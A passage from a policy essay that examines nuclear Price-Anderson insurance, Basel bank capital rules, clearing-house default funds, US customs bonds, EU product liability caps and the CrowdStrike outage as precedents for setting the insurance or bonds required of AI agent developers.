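A surcharge of up to 5% on the premiums can raise this to $16.3 billion, the cap on the industry's liability. Congress has undertaken to review any accident whose damages exceed the cap and take whatever action it considers necessary, so further compensation for victims would depend on a vote. The Act does not specify where the money would come from, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025).

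In exchange for the cap, the law makes it easier for victims to claim. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the NRC, explains that after a severe release of radioactive material, people need to prove only their loss and that the material caused it. They can claim from the operator alone, even if a supplier's faulty part caused the release, because the operator's cover extends to its suppliers.

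### Cover that grows and shrinks with the industry

In 1957 private insurers could offer only $60 million of coverage, so the government promised up to $500 million more. In 1975 Congress added retrospective premiums of up to $5 million a reactor, and each new reactor then reduced the government's share. That share reached zero for large reactors in November 1982, when the NRC licensed the 80th such reactor. The table's 2018 count comes from Congressional Research Service (2018).

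| Year | Reactors in the pool | Most each could owe | Private insurance | Total for one accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 80 | $5 million | $160 million | $560 million |
| 2018 | 102 | $121.3 million | $450 million | $12.8 billion |
| 2025 | 95 | $158.0 million | $500 million | $15.5 billion |

The total rose after 2018 because the premium per reactor went up, even though the pool had fewer reactors. At the 2025 rate, 102 reactors would provide $16.6 billion, so the loss of seven reactors has reduced the cover for future victims by $1.1 billion. Owners plan to restart three closed reactors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026), and these would add about $474 million.

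This is an odd way to set the cover for a single accident. If a reactor in Iowa closes, less money is available to the victims of a meltdown in Pennsylvania, though the harm is the same. The number of reactors measures how much the industry can pay and is only loosely related to the damages it might owe.

Private insurance for reactors has not quite kept up with inflation. The $60 million available in 1957 was worth about $540 million in 2019, by the inflation figures Arceneaux and colleagues use, compared with $500 million of cover today. Nearly all the real growth in private cover has come from the debts that reactor owners owe one another. If insurers are equally slow to expand cover for AI agents, a requirement that rises with deployment will need another source of money.

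### Power multiplied by people

For reactors that produce more than 10 megawatts of heat but less than 100 megawatts of electricity, the required insurance is

$185 × heat output in kilowatts × population factor

The population factor runs from 1 to 2. To find it, the owner draws a circle around the reactor with a radius in miles equal to the square root of the reactor's heat output in megawatts. The owner then divides the population of each town or district in the circle by the square of its distance from the reactor in miles, and adds up the results. A total of up to 1,000 gives a factor of 1. The factor rises to 1.2 when the total passes 1,000 and by another 0.2 with every further 2,000, reaching 2 above 9,000.

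For example, a reactor that produces 100 megawatts of heat has a base amount of $18.5 million and a circle with a 10-mile radius. A town of 20,000 people two miles away adds 5,000 to the total, and a city of 250,000 people ten miles away adds 2,500. The total of 7,500 gives a factor of 1.8, so the owner needs $33.3 million of insurance. If the town were eight miles away, it would add about 310, the factor would fall to 1.2 and the owner would need $22.2 million.

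The rule also has a minimum of $4.5 million and a maximum of $74 million:

| Heat output | Hardly anyone nearby (factor 1) | Many people nearby (factor 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 megawatts | $4.5 million (minimum) | $7.4 million |
| 100 megawatts | $18.5 million | $37 million |
| 200 megawatts | $37 million | $74 million |
| 300 megawatts | $55.5 million | $74 million (maximum) |

The formula is a useful precedent for AI because it combines how much damage a machine could do with how many people it could reach. Multiplying the two makes sense because an agent can do little harm if it has very little power or can affect almost no one. Both inputs are also hard to manipulate, since the reactor's licence states its power and the census records the population. A regulator would find it harder to measure what an AI agent can do. And because a faulty agent can reach people anywhere, the formula would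 have to replace nearby population with something like the number of accounts the agent can access.

But the formula gives population too little weight. A reactor ten miles from a city of a million people already gets the highest population factor, so a city of ten million would not raise it. For large reactors, which could do the most harm, the required insurance does not depend on population at all.

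### Small reactors and the gaps between the rules

When several small reactors share a site, their owner needs only as much insurance as the reactor with the highest requirement would need alone, as long as the policy covers them all. Ten 20-megawatt reactors in a remote place therefore need $4.5 million of cover in total, while a single reactor producing the same 200 megawatts of heat would need $37 million. American law applies the same rule to tanker fleets. The rule is a mistake in both cases, but it is worse for reactors because ten of one design on one site are much more likely to fail together than ten ships at sea.

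An even bigger jump comes at 100 megawatts of electricity. NuScale, a reactor company, has designed a plant with up to six 77-megawatt reactors in one pool of water. The Congressional Research Service calculates that a policy of at most $74 million would cover all six. Because each is under 100 megawatts, the owner would owe nothing for accidents elsewhere. The government would pay damages above the insurance, up to a total of $560 million. The owner of a single 462-megawatt reactor, which would generate as much electricity, would need $500 million of insurance and would owe up to $158 million more. NRC staff have studied this "potential inequity", according to the agency's *Resolved Policy Issues*.

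Reactors of 100 to 300 megawatts get a discount if they share a site. A group with a combined capacity of up to 1,300 megawatts counts as one reactor, so six 120-megawatt reactors could owe $165.9 million with the surcharge, while six separate large reactors would owe $995.6 million. A 300-megawatt reactor on its own gets no discount and owes as much as one three times its size. Fletcher (2026) reports in *How The U.S. Is Removing Regulatory Hurdles To Increase Nuclear Power* that the NRC has approved construction of the country's first small modular reactor, a 300-megawatt unit in Tennessee.

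In 2024 Congress renewed the Act for 40 years, until the end of 2065. The final draft of Arceneaux and colleagues' report had recommended renewing it for only ten, so that Congress could reconsider the rules as new kinds of reactor arrived. Congress can still amend the Act at any time, but it doesn't have to revisit it before the 2065 expiry.

In March 2026 the NRC extended the insurance rules to reactors that use its new licensing route for advanced designs, but left the formula's rate, minimum and maximum unchanged. In April it proposed separate rules for microreactors, which companies hope to deploy in large numbers from a single design (Orrick's *NRC Proposes New Framework to Enable High-Volume Microreactor Deployment* (2026)). That proposal would also amend the insurance regulations. In *Insuring Small Modular Nuclear Reactors*, an insurance broker's account, Rispoli (2026) expects regulators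 and insurers to rely more on the risk of each design, because the present rules were developed for large, traditional reactors.

### Do the owners police each other?

Retrospective premiums give every owner a reason to care about safety at other companies' reactors, but each owner's stake is small. Suppose a $10 million yearly inspection programme would cut the yearly chance of a $15 billion accident somewhere in the industry by 0.1 percentage points. It would save the industry $15 million a year on average, but the owner of one reactor would save only about $158,000, so no small owner would pay for it alone. If all 95 reactors shared the cost, each would pay about $105,000, less than it would save. The owners therefore need a joint body to police safety across the industry.

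Nuclear operators have the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects plants and shares good practice. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how a utility once ignored INPO's warnings, so INPO took them to the company's board and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which led to the dismissal of the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer.

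It is less clear that the shared debt makes INPO effective. Owners have been liable for retrospective premiums since the 1970s, but they set up INPO only after the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They must belong to INPO to join a mutual insurer that covers damage to their own plants, not claims by the public. Trout also credits peer pressure, the threat of regulation and the industry's shared reputation. No accident has yet exhausted the first layer, so no owner has had to pay a retrospective premium.

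Sharing the debt also reduces what the responsible owner pays. If a company with a single reactor caused a $15.5 billion accident, it would pay $158 million, about 1% of the damages. Its insurer would pay $500 million, and the other owners would pay the rest.

Nuclear companies have another strong reason to be careful, because an accident can destroy their own plant. The clean-up at Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, nearly 14 times the $71 million that insurers paid for claims and legal costs. An AI developer might be able to withdraw a faulty update quickly and keep its business, even if its agents had done enormous damage to other people. Without the risk of a similar loss, more of the developer's incentive to be careful would have to come from liability.

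### Trout's case for copying the nuclear model

Trout argues that frontier AI developers should have the same kind of liability for catastrophes as reactor operators. The developer alone would be liable, without proof of fault, up to a cap, and would have to buy insurance. Trout expects insurers to pool their money, as they did for reactors, because the possible losses are so large. A single pool would have no rivals to copy its safety research, so it would have more reason to pay for some.

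*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives evidence that nuclear insurers took the risk seriously. American Nuclear Insurers inspects plants and charges higher premiums for those it rates as worse, and its ratings correlate with the NRC's findings. A 1981 study used premiums to infer that insurers expected about one serious accident in every 400 years of operating one reactor, while a government-commissioned report estimated one in every 20,000 years. Trout cites a 1992 review of actual events that favoured the insurers' estimate.

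The insurers' estimate looks much too high for the years since. With 94 reactors, it would mean a serious accident about every four years, but the United States has had none as bad as Three Mile Island since 1979. Insurers' pessimism about a new technology may be good, but their estimate is only weak evidence that they can measure such a risk accurately.

Trout's defence of the cap starts from the judgment-proof problem, which is that a firm cannot pay damages greater than its assets. Trout argues that a cap set well above a firm's assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would make the firm more careful than unlimited liability without insurance. A cap much higher than, say, $200 billion would probably make firms do less without making them safer, Trout adds, and insurance would be too expensive with no cap.

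This is a reasonable argument for a very high cap, but Price-Anderson does not meet Trout's condition. A utility worth $30 billion with one reactor pays at most $166 million towards the public's losses, far less than it could afford. Copying Price-Anderson's amounts as well as its structure would therefore protect the richest AI developers from paying for most of the harm they might cause. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) also raises the problem of how to define an AI incident.

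### How large is the subsidy?

Critics call the cap a subsidy because reactor owners neither pay for nor insure against damage above it. Arceneaux and colleagues collected estimates from owners' licence applications, which put the cost of the most severe accident outside the plant at between $6.05 billion and $56.8 billion. The $16.3 billion cap would cover the lowest estimate in full but only 29% of the highest, leaving $40.5 billion unpaid.

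The yearly value of the subsidy is this unpaid amount multiplied by the chance of the accident, and it depends almost entirely on that chance. At one in 20,000, the subsidy is about $2 million per reactor, or roughly 25 cents for each megawatt-hour that a large reactor generates. At one in 400, it is about $100 million. Both figures are probably too high, because those odds are for any serious damage to a reactor's core, and such damage can cost the public fairly little, as it did at Three Mile Island. If only one such accident in a hundred reached $56.8 billion, the subsidy would be between $20,000 and $1 million a year.

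Supporters reply that the system guarantees victims money that they might get much later, or not at all, from an ordinary lawsuit. It has also cost taxpayers very little so far. But a subsidy for rare disasters costs almost nothing until one happens, so a few decades of low costs are weak evidence that the subsidy is small.

### When several reactors fail, or their owners cannot pay

Retrospective premiums work best when one reactor fails and the other owners stay in business. In 2011 an earthquake and tsunami caused radioactive releases from three reactors at Fukushima, with damages to the public of more than $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service counts a similar American disaster as three accidents, which would raise the liability limit to $47.8 billion, about half the Fukushima damages.

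Reactor owners might not be able to pay the shared debt on schedule. The yearly maximum applies to each accident separately, so three accidents could cost an owner $74 million per reactor per year. Arceneaux and colleagues estimate that owners can afford between $20 million and $50 million.

If one design flaw caused accidents at ten sites and each counted separately, the limit would rise to about $163 billion, nearly all of it in retrospective premiums. The owners' income would not rise with it, so even if every owner paid $50 million per reactor each year, the industry would take 33 years to raise the money.

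A single accident could also weaken the pool if regulators closed every reactor of the same design. Japan gradually took all its reactors offline after Fukushima. If 30 of the 95 reactors closed and their owners stopped paying, the pool would shrink from $15 billion to $10.3 billion.

The NRC has some protection against this. Owners must show every year that they could pay. They can do so with a surety bond, a letter of credit, government securities held in escrow or their expected cash flow, but that cash flow would disappear if their reactors closed. If an owner defaults, the NRC may pay on its behalf and take a claim on its property, though the claim might be worth very little if the company's main asset is a closed reactor. Congress's audit office looked into the insurance rules because limited liability companies own some of the plants (GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*).

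Frontier AI would be harder to cover this way because far fewer companies could share the debt. If the pool had five equal members, the failure of one would remove a fifth of it, compared with about 1% for one reactor among 95. Friedman's proposal for shared liability among AI firms has the same problem. A flaw in a tool or dataset that all five used could also produce claims against every member at once, leaving no unaffected company to pay for the others.

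## Banks, clearing houses and importers: sums that follow volume, and some that grow faster than size

A reactor's power hardly changes from year to year, so its owner seldom has to recalculate its insurance, but the number of AI agents running on one model can double in a month. Financial and customs rules are better precedents for such growth because the sums they require follow the volume of business. The sum required of a bank depends on its income over three years, and for large banks it grows faster than the bank does. The sum required of a clearing house member changes daily, and an importer's bond is reviewed monthly.

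### Rising rates for larger banks

Banks must hold capital against operational risk, the risk of losing money through fraud, system failures, lawsuits or mistakes. The international standard, the Basel Committee's *OPE25 Standardised approach*, counts hacking, data-entry errors and faulty models among these losses, so it would probably include much of the damage an AI agent could do at a bank. Capital, which comes from shareholders rather than lenders, lets a bank absorb losses and still pay what it owes, though it isn't set aside in a fund for victims. The requirement therefore works like Shavell's minimum asset rule, with a minimum that rises with the bank's size.

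The formula starts from a "business indicator", which combines a bank's interest, fee and trading results over three years. The bank needs capital equal to 12% of the first €1 billion of this indicator, 15% of the part between €1 billion and €30 billion, and 18% of anything above that.

| Business indicator | Capital | Share of the indicator |
|---|---|---|
| €0.5 billion | €60 million | 12% |
| €1 billion | €120 million | 12% |
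| €5 billion | €720 million | 14.4% |
| €30 billion | €4.47 billion | 14.9% |
| €40 billion | €6.27 billion | 15.7% |

The last bank's indicator is 80 times the first bank's, and its capital is about 105 times as large.

Each higher rate applies only to the part of the indicator above the threshold, as with income tax, so a bank gains almost nothing by staying just below a threshold. A bank whose indicator is €1 million above the €30 billion threshold needs only €180,000 more capital than a bank exactly at it. By contrast, the yearly cover required for fuel tanks doubles at the 101st tank.

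Rising rates give a bank a reason to split up. Forty banks with indicators of €1 billion each would need €4.8 billion in total, €1.47 billion less than one bank with an indicator of €40 billion. An AI developer could likewise spread its agents among subsidiaries, so a rule like this would have to treat the corporate group as a single entity.

If operational losses within a bank were independent, a large bank would need less capital for each euro of business, as the correlation formula in the first section shows. The Basel rates assume that it needs more. The economists Curti, Frame and Mihov found that among large American bank holding companies, the largest lost more to operational failures per dollar of assets. Most of the difference came from failures in how banks treated clients and designed products. A plausible reason is that a bank can sell the same misleading product in every branch.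 The finding supports a rate that rises with size, but it doesn't establish how steeply the rate should rise for AI agents.

A bank's own record can also change the sum. The Basel formula multiplies the capital in the table, B, by

ln(e − 1 + (L/B)^0.8)

where L is 15 times the bank's average yearly operational losses over the past ten years. For the €40 billion bank, the multiplier is 1 if those losses average €418 million a year. With no losses at all the bank would need €3.4 billion, with twice the losses €7.8 billion, and with ten times the losses €13.1 billion. The adjustment is gentle, since a tenfold increase in losses only about doubles the capital. National supervisors can also remove it by setting the multiplier to 1 for every bank.

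A bank with less than five years of good loss data normally uses the size formula alone. Most developers of AI agents would also lack that much data, so a rule for them would have to start with volume and add their loss records later.

The three-year average would be a bigger problem for AI. If a company's indicator rose from €100 million to €1 billion and then to €10 billion in successive years, the average would be €3.7 billion. The company would need €525 million of capital, about a third of the €1.47 billion it would need if only the latest year counted.

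### The surcharge on systemically important banks

The largest international banks must hold extra capital because their failure could bring down other banks. Under the Basel standards, regulators score each bank on its size, its links to other banks, its foreign business, its complexity and how hard it would be to replace. The score puts the bank in a band with a surcharge of 1% to 3.5% of its risk-weighted assets (its assets adjusted for how risky they are).

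This surcharge can grow much faster than the bank does. A bank with €500 billion of risk-weighted assets in the 1% band holds an extra €5 billion of capital. If it doubles in size and moves to the 2% band, it holds an extra €20 billion, four times as much. Unlike the 12%, 15% and 18% rates, the higher percentage applies to all of the bank's risk-weighted assets, so the requirement jumps when a bank moves up a band. A bank with €1 trillion of risk-weighted assets needs another €5 billion if it moves from 1% to 1.5%.

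A similar score for AI could measure how much other organizations depend on a developer, which a count of agents would not. If two developers each run a million agents, but hospitals and payment companies rely on only one of them and could not switch quickly, that developer's failure would do far more harm.

American regulators proposed a US version of the latest Basel rules in 2023, for banks with at least $100 billion in assets. They replaced that proposal in March 2026 and raised the threshold to $700 billion, according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026). Banks above the threshold would calculate their capital requirement one way instead of the current two, according to Orrick's *Federal banking regulators propose updates to modernize regulatory capital framework* (2026). They would use a standard method for operational risk instead of their own models. Smaller banks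 could choose whether to adopt the new approach (RegAlert (2026)), so the mandatory rules would change abruptly at $700 billion.

The new version also has lower charges for activities with a record of smaller operational losses, such as investment management. An AI rule could likewise set lower rates for low-risk tasks. A second proposal would revise the surcharge on systemically important banks, according to OBA's *Regulators release proposals to ease bank capital requirements* (2026).

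Together the changes would reduce banks' required capital by $87.7 billion, including a cut of about 4.8% for the largest banks (Aschettino and Pippett, *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules*). The changes were still proposals in mid-June 2026, with the comment period about to end (Holland & Knight, 2026).

### Clearing houses and the two-member rule

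A clearing house stands between the buyers and sellers of financial contracts. If a buyer fails, the clearing house still owes the seller, so it takes security, called margin, from both sides. Every day, members whose contracts have lost value pay the loss in cash. All members also deposit initial margin, which covers what the clearing house might lose while it closes out a failed member's contracts. International standards call for enough initial margin to cover losses in at least 99% of likely outcomes over that period.

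Margin depends on a member's positions, not its size. A large bank with few contracts deposits little, while a small firm that doubles its positions in the morning could owe roughly twice as much margin as before by evening. An AI rule would need to adjust the required sum about as quickly when a deployment grows.

For worse cases, members also pay into a shared default fund. International standards require a clearing house that is important in several countries or handles especially complex contracts to hold enough to cover its losses if the two members whose failure would cost it most failed at once in "extreme but plausible" conditions. European law requires this of every clearing house. This rule assumes joint failure, unlike the American rules for tanker fleets and small reactors.

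Suppose a clearing house has five members whose failures would cost it €400 million, €300 million, €200 million, €100 million and €50 million beyond their margin. It needs €700 million to cover the two largest losses. If 20 more members join, each with a possible €50 million loss, the requirement stays the same even though total possible losses rise from €1.05 billion to €2.05 billion. The requirement depends on the two largest exposures, not the total, so it is adequate only if no more than a few members fail together.

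In September 2018, a private trader in Norway who had bet on the gap between Nordic and German electricity prices could not meet a margin call from Nasdaq Clearing, a clearing house in Stockholm. Closing out the contracts cost €114 million more than the margin the trader had posted. Nasdaq paid €7 million of this, and the other members lost €107 million of their €166 million default fund. The remaining €59 million would have covered about half of a second loss of the same size. The members had to refill the fund within days.

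The rule had the right form, but the clearing house had underestimated how far prices could move. A regulator would find it even harder to judge what is extreme but plausible for AI agents, because they have no long price history to test against.

Clearing houses also have a protection that AI developers lack. One side of each contract gains what the other loses, so a price move cannot make all members lose at once. A flaw in an AI model can make every agent running on it lose money without anyone gaining. If 50 companies ran agents on that model, a fund sized to cover losses at the two largest could fall far short of the total.

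### Customs bonds: a tenth of last year's duties

US importers have to guarantee that they will pay the duties on their goods. Most regular importers use a continuous bond, which covers all their shipments for a year. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) generally sets the amount at 10% of the duties, taxes and fees from the previous 12 months, rounded up, with a minimum of $50,000, according to Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The New Customs Enforcement Realities* (2026).

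The importer's bond is probably the best existing model for a sum that follows the number or value of autonomous actions. Each shipment raises the required bond in proportion to the money at stake, so an importer of expensive steel at a high tariff needs a larger bond than one that brings in the same number of crates duty-free.

A tenth of a year's duties is about five weeks' worth. CBP can manage with so little because it can stop the next shipment if an importer doesn't pay. A worst-case sum for AI agents, like the one in the section on oil spills, would also depend on how quickly someone could stop them. Five weeks would be more than enough for an agent that empties accounts in public view, but far too short for one that makes small accounting errors for a year. Customs debts have this problem too, because CBP can raise the duty on a shipment long after releasing the goods.

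CBP checks every continuous bond monthly (Mondaq's *Bond Insufficiency Notices Are at an All-Time High*). An importer whose bond is too small usually has 15 days to fix it, although CBP can demand more security immediately if the risk is urgent. CBP may block the importer's shipments until the bond is fixed. CBP's *Electronic Bond Transmission* proposal (February 2026) would keep these powers and move nearly all bonds and notices online. It also states that each year of a continuous bond is a separate period of liability, so claims from one year do not use up the next year's cover. The cover under California's bond for self-driving cars does not renew each year.

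### When tariffs rose in 2025

Before January 2025, more than 90% of continuous bonds were at the $50,000 minimum, according to S&P Global's *US importers scramble to manage huge hike in bond outlay* (2025). Then tariffs went up. The table shows the effect on a company that imports $1 million of goods a month, before rounding:

| Tariff | Duties in a year | Bond |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $50,000 |
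| 5% | $600,000 | $60,000 |
| 10% | $1.2 million | $120,000 |
| 25% | $3 million | $300,000 |

The company's business is the same in every row. National customs revenue rose from $77 billion in fiscal 2024 to $195 billion in fiscal 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump's tariff revenue is soaring off a 'significant increase,' budget watchdog says*).

US Customs and Border Protection found 27,479 cases of insufficient bonds in fiscal 2025, with a combined value of almost $3.6 billion, or an average of about $130,000. The number of cases and their combined value were both records, according to News Express' *Trump tariffs leave importers with record-breaking $3.5 billion US customs bond funding*. One carmaker's bond rose by 550%, and the largest bonds reached $450 million. At one customs broker, clients with bonds of $100,000 or more typically had to triple them, and one needed a bond 15 times as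 large.

The premium, about 1% of the bond a year, was the smaller part of the cost. Sureties also began asking for collateral, usually cash or a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay). Crowe's *Bond Sufficiency Amid Rising Tariffs* reports that sureties demanded up to 110% of the bond from importers with weak finances, and the collateral could stay tied up for at least 314 days after the bond expired. For a $300,000 bond, an importer might pay a $3,000 annual premium but have to provide $330,000 in collateral.

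Replacing a bond partway through the year made this worse. If an importer replaced a $100,000 bond with a $300,000 one, the first bond still secured earlier shipments, so the surety looked for finances that could support $400,000. Foley & Lardner add that sureties are stricter with new and fast-growing companies and those that depend heavily on one country or supplier. A surety for AI agents would have similar reasons to worry about a young company that runs everything on one model.

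The bonds rose automatically but were harder to reduce. The Supreme Court struck down the emergency-powers tariffs in February 2026, although other tariffs replaced them, according to Trucordia's *How Tariff Changes Are Driving Up U.S. Customs Bond Requirements*. To get a smaller bond and their collateral back, importers had to apply to the surety, which would first audit the paperwork.

### Importers who understate what they owe

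The formula relies on honest declarations. An importer that declares half the true value of its goods pays only half the duty it owes, and can then post half the bond it should. The importers most likely to cheat can therefore post the smallest bonds relative to what they owe.

Between January 2020 and August 2026, CBP's audits found $1.16 billion in lost revenue from foreign importers, and the agency recovered about $35.7 million of it, or 3% (Newsroom America, *CBP to Require CTPAT Validation for Foreign Importers of Record*, 2026). Many of these companies have no American assets for CBP to seize. *Strengthening Customs Enforcement*, an executive order of June 2026 (Trump, 2026), requires officials to raise the minimum bond and to make importers keep a minimum of American assets, bonding or both. It also restricts foreign importers' use of continuous bonds unless they show that the revenue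 is fully protected.

According to Shapiro's *Executive Order 14411 and Strengthening Customs Enforcement* (2026), no new bond amount had followed by mid-October. But CBP has tightened access by requiring foreign importers, from January 5, 2027, to pass a security programme that includes a site visit, or to file through a customs broker that has passed it.

An AI rule that relied on each company's own count of its agents' actions would have the same weakness. A regulator could check a company's payment figures against records from banks and card networks, but would find it much harder to get an outside record of how many files an agent had edited or deleted.

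### Sums that rise in bad times

Critics object that requirements like these are highest when money is hardest to raise, a problem economists call procyclicality. Clearing houses raise margin when prices swing, which is when members may already be losing money and banks may be reluctant to lend. A member that sells assets to raise cash can push prices down further and cause more margin calls. In 2025, importers had to pay higher tariffs and post more collateral in the same months. An AI developer could face a higher requirement just after an accident, when customers were leaving and insurers were raising their prices.

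Margin rises in a crisis because the risk has risen, and if a clearing house kept it low, the other members would bear more of the loss when one of them failed. European rules soften the increase by allowing a clearing house to add a 25% buffer to its margin in calm markets and use it up when markets become volatile. If the margin a member needs then rises from €100 million to €150 million, the member has to find €25 million at short notice instead of €50 million. An importer can similarly buy a larger bond than it currently needs, which one broker considers much cheaper than having cash tied up in collateral later.

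The objection is weaker for AI agents than for imports. A company with goods already at sea cannot easily reduce the duty it will owe, but a developer can switch off half its agents in an afternoon and so need a smaller bond. Shutting agents down would still hurt customers who depend on them, and a regulator might hesitate to force it on a developer that hospitals or banks rely on.

Smoothing the requirement over several years would soften these shocks, but it would also leave fast-growing companies with too little cover. Suppose a company's agents handle $10 million a month for 11 months and then $100 million in the twelfth. A customs-style total for the year is $210 million, but the latest month's volume is equivalent to $1.2 billion a year. A bond based on the total would be less than a fifth of what the company needs at its current volume.

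A rule could avoid much of this trade-off by basing the bond on the number of actions in the latest week, multiplied by the average loss per action over several years. The weekly count would quickly reflect 100,000 new agents, while the long average would keep one bad month from tripling every company's bond. But a new model may be riskier than the older models used to calculate that average, so the regulator would also need the power to raise the assumed loss per action as soon as it learned of a serious fault.

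## One defect in every copy: product liability caps and the CrowdStrike outage

A customs bond rises with the volume of an importer's business, but volume alone doesn't determine who pays when every copy of a product has the same defect. Product liability law, software contracts and insurance policies each handle this differently. For about 40 years, European law let countries cap total liability for all the injuries caused by one defect. Software companies often limit what they owe a customer to the fees that customer paid. Insurers count "occurrences", and how they count them can determine whether a policy pays $20 million or nothing.

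### One cap for all identical products

The European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985) made producers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault. It let each member state cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from "identical items with the same defect". The cap had to be at least 70 million ECU, the euro's predecessor, and did not limit claims for damaged property. Germany set its cap at €85 million, according to Universität Potsdam's outline of the German law.

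If the claims came to more than the cap, German law reduced every victim's payment in the same proportion. Suppose each victim has a claim of €100,000:

| People injured | Total claims | Most the producer owes | Each person receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | €10 million | €10 million | €100,000 |
| 850 | €85 million | €85 million | €100,000 |
| 8,500 | €850 million | €85 million | €10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | €100 billion | €85 million | €85 |

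After the 850th victim, further injuries add nothing to what the producer owes. Like the flat cap for offshore wells, this cap benefits the largest companies most. A company that sold 1,000 machines with a shared defect would owe at most €85,000 per machine, while one that sold 10 million would owe at most €8.50.

The cap also gives companies a reason to describe their products as identical, because two separate defects would mean two separate caps. A rule that counted robotaxis by software version would give companies a reason to describe them as different. An AI developer would probably argue that all its agents were identical items, even if customers had given them different instructions and tools.

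The German cap was milder than it looks in the table, because it applied only to liability without fault. The directive did not affect victims' other rights, so anyone who could prove negligence could sue for the full amount under ordinary German law. By contrast, an American tanker owner's liability can remain capped even after ordinary negligence.

The 1985 directive described a liability cap as inappropriate given the legal traditions of most member states, and allowed one only because some countries had a different tradition. It also required the Council to review its amounts every five years, but European Commission (2000) still gave the minimum cap as €70 million.

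### Why Europe is dropping the cap

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces the old rules. It covers software, whether installed or used over the internet, and treats companies that provide AI systems as manufacturers. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026 (European Parliament, *Liability for defective products*). Germany's Bundestag passed the national version in October (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Under the bill behind it, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the overall cap for personal injury disappears.

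Two of the reasons for the reform are also arguments against a cap. Injured people had found it hard to get compensation, partly because of restrictions on what they could claim. The new directive also aims to protect people equally across the single market, so member states may no longer keep rules stricter or weaker than the common ones. With a national cap, a victim in one country could receive far less than someone with the same injury in another.

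Germany will keep applying the old law, including the cap, to products that were on the market by December 8, 2026. The cap may protect carmakers for years but will probably not protect AI developers for long. If an update or continuous learning substantially modifies a product, the new directive treats the product as entering the market on the date of the change. A model released in 2025 could therefore lose the cap at its next major update.

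Two other changes matter when many copies share a fault. A manufacturer stays responsible for a product for as long as it can send updates, so it can be liable for a faulty update years after the sale. A court can also find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. If courts apply this to software, the first person to win a case over a flaw in an AI model may spare everyone else harmed by that flaw most of the work of proving their own cases.

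### Harm the directive leaves out

Removing the cap will probably matter less for AI agents than for cars or medical devices, because the directive covers only certain kinds of harm.

| What a flaw in an AI system does | Does the new directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Makes a household robot injure someone | Yes |
| Deletes a person's private photos | Yes, unless they can restore them for free |
| Deletes a company's customer database | No, because the data is for professional use |
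| Makes a bad investment with a person's savings | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Leaks private messages | No, though data-protection law may apply |
| Gives a patient dangerously wrong advice | Probably not, because information is not a product |

The last row follows Wagner (2026), *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, an expert opinion for the Bundestag. Wagner, a law professor in Berlin, concludes that a chatbot's developer would not be liable under this law for grossly wrong medical advice, even if it made someone ill. Wagner supports that exclusion but finds it absurd that, if a defective product causes a pile-up, the owner of a private car can claim for the damage under the product liability law but the owner of a van used only for work cannot.

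Excluded victims may still have a claim under other laws, usually if they can prove fault. But the agents with the most money at stake are used by businesses, and the damage they do is mostly to company data and bank balances. For those losses, the contract between the developer and its customer matters much more than the directive.

The directive also does nothing to ensure that a producer can pay. It leaves member states to decide whether to set up a compensation scheme for cases where the producer is insolvent.

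### Insurers barely objected to losing the cap

The German insurers' association, GDV, expects the reform to bring more lawsuits, and longer and more complicated ones. In its *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, from January 2026, it said it could not yet put a figure on the cost but expected it to be considerable. It attributed the cost to the new evidence rules and the larger number of companies that victims can sue, and did not mention the end of the cap.

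Bundesrat's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), the response from the chamber that represents the German states, lists the loss of the liability cap among the new burdens on manufacturers. The industry federation BDI objected to the loss of liability limits, according to Lobbyregister (2026), the Bundestag's register of lobbying.

One likely reason for the difference is that insurers write a limit into each policy. If a court orders a manufacturer to pay €500 million and its policy has a limit of €50 million, the insurer owes €50 million whether or not the law caps liability. The insurers' silence is some evidence against the claim that nobody will insure a producer without a legal cap, but it is weak because their association may have had bigger worries.

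The insurers cared more about keeping a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. GDV considers this defence important for keeping the risk insurable. But Wagner knows of no case in 40 years in which a German manufacturer used it successfully, so it can hardly have saved insurers much so far.

The defence might be more useful to an AI developer, because researchers often cannot explain why a model behaves as it does. However, while the developer can still update the model, it has to keep up with new research and fix defects that become discoverable. The directive's recitals also state that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm. A developer would therefore struggle to avoid liability by arguing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly.

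Germany holds drug companies strictly liable for harm from their medicines, even from effects that nobody could have recognised when the drug went on sale, and requires them to show in advance that they have cover for claims. This is a closer precedent for AI than the general product law because it requires proof of financial responsibility for a product sold in millions of identical copies.

### The CrowdStrike outage

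On July 19, 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software. The update made the software look for a 21st piece of data when there were only 20, which crashed the computers. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had already crashed.

The harm continued after CrowdStrike stopped the update, because staff had to repair many of the machines by hand. A robotaxi company that finds a gradual fault can park its cars after a few crashes, but CrowdStrike had no chance to stop after a few failures. It could have sent the update to a small group of computers first, and it adopted such staged releases after the outage.

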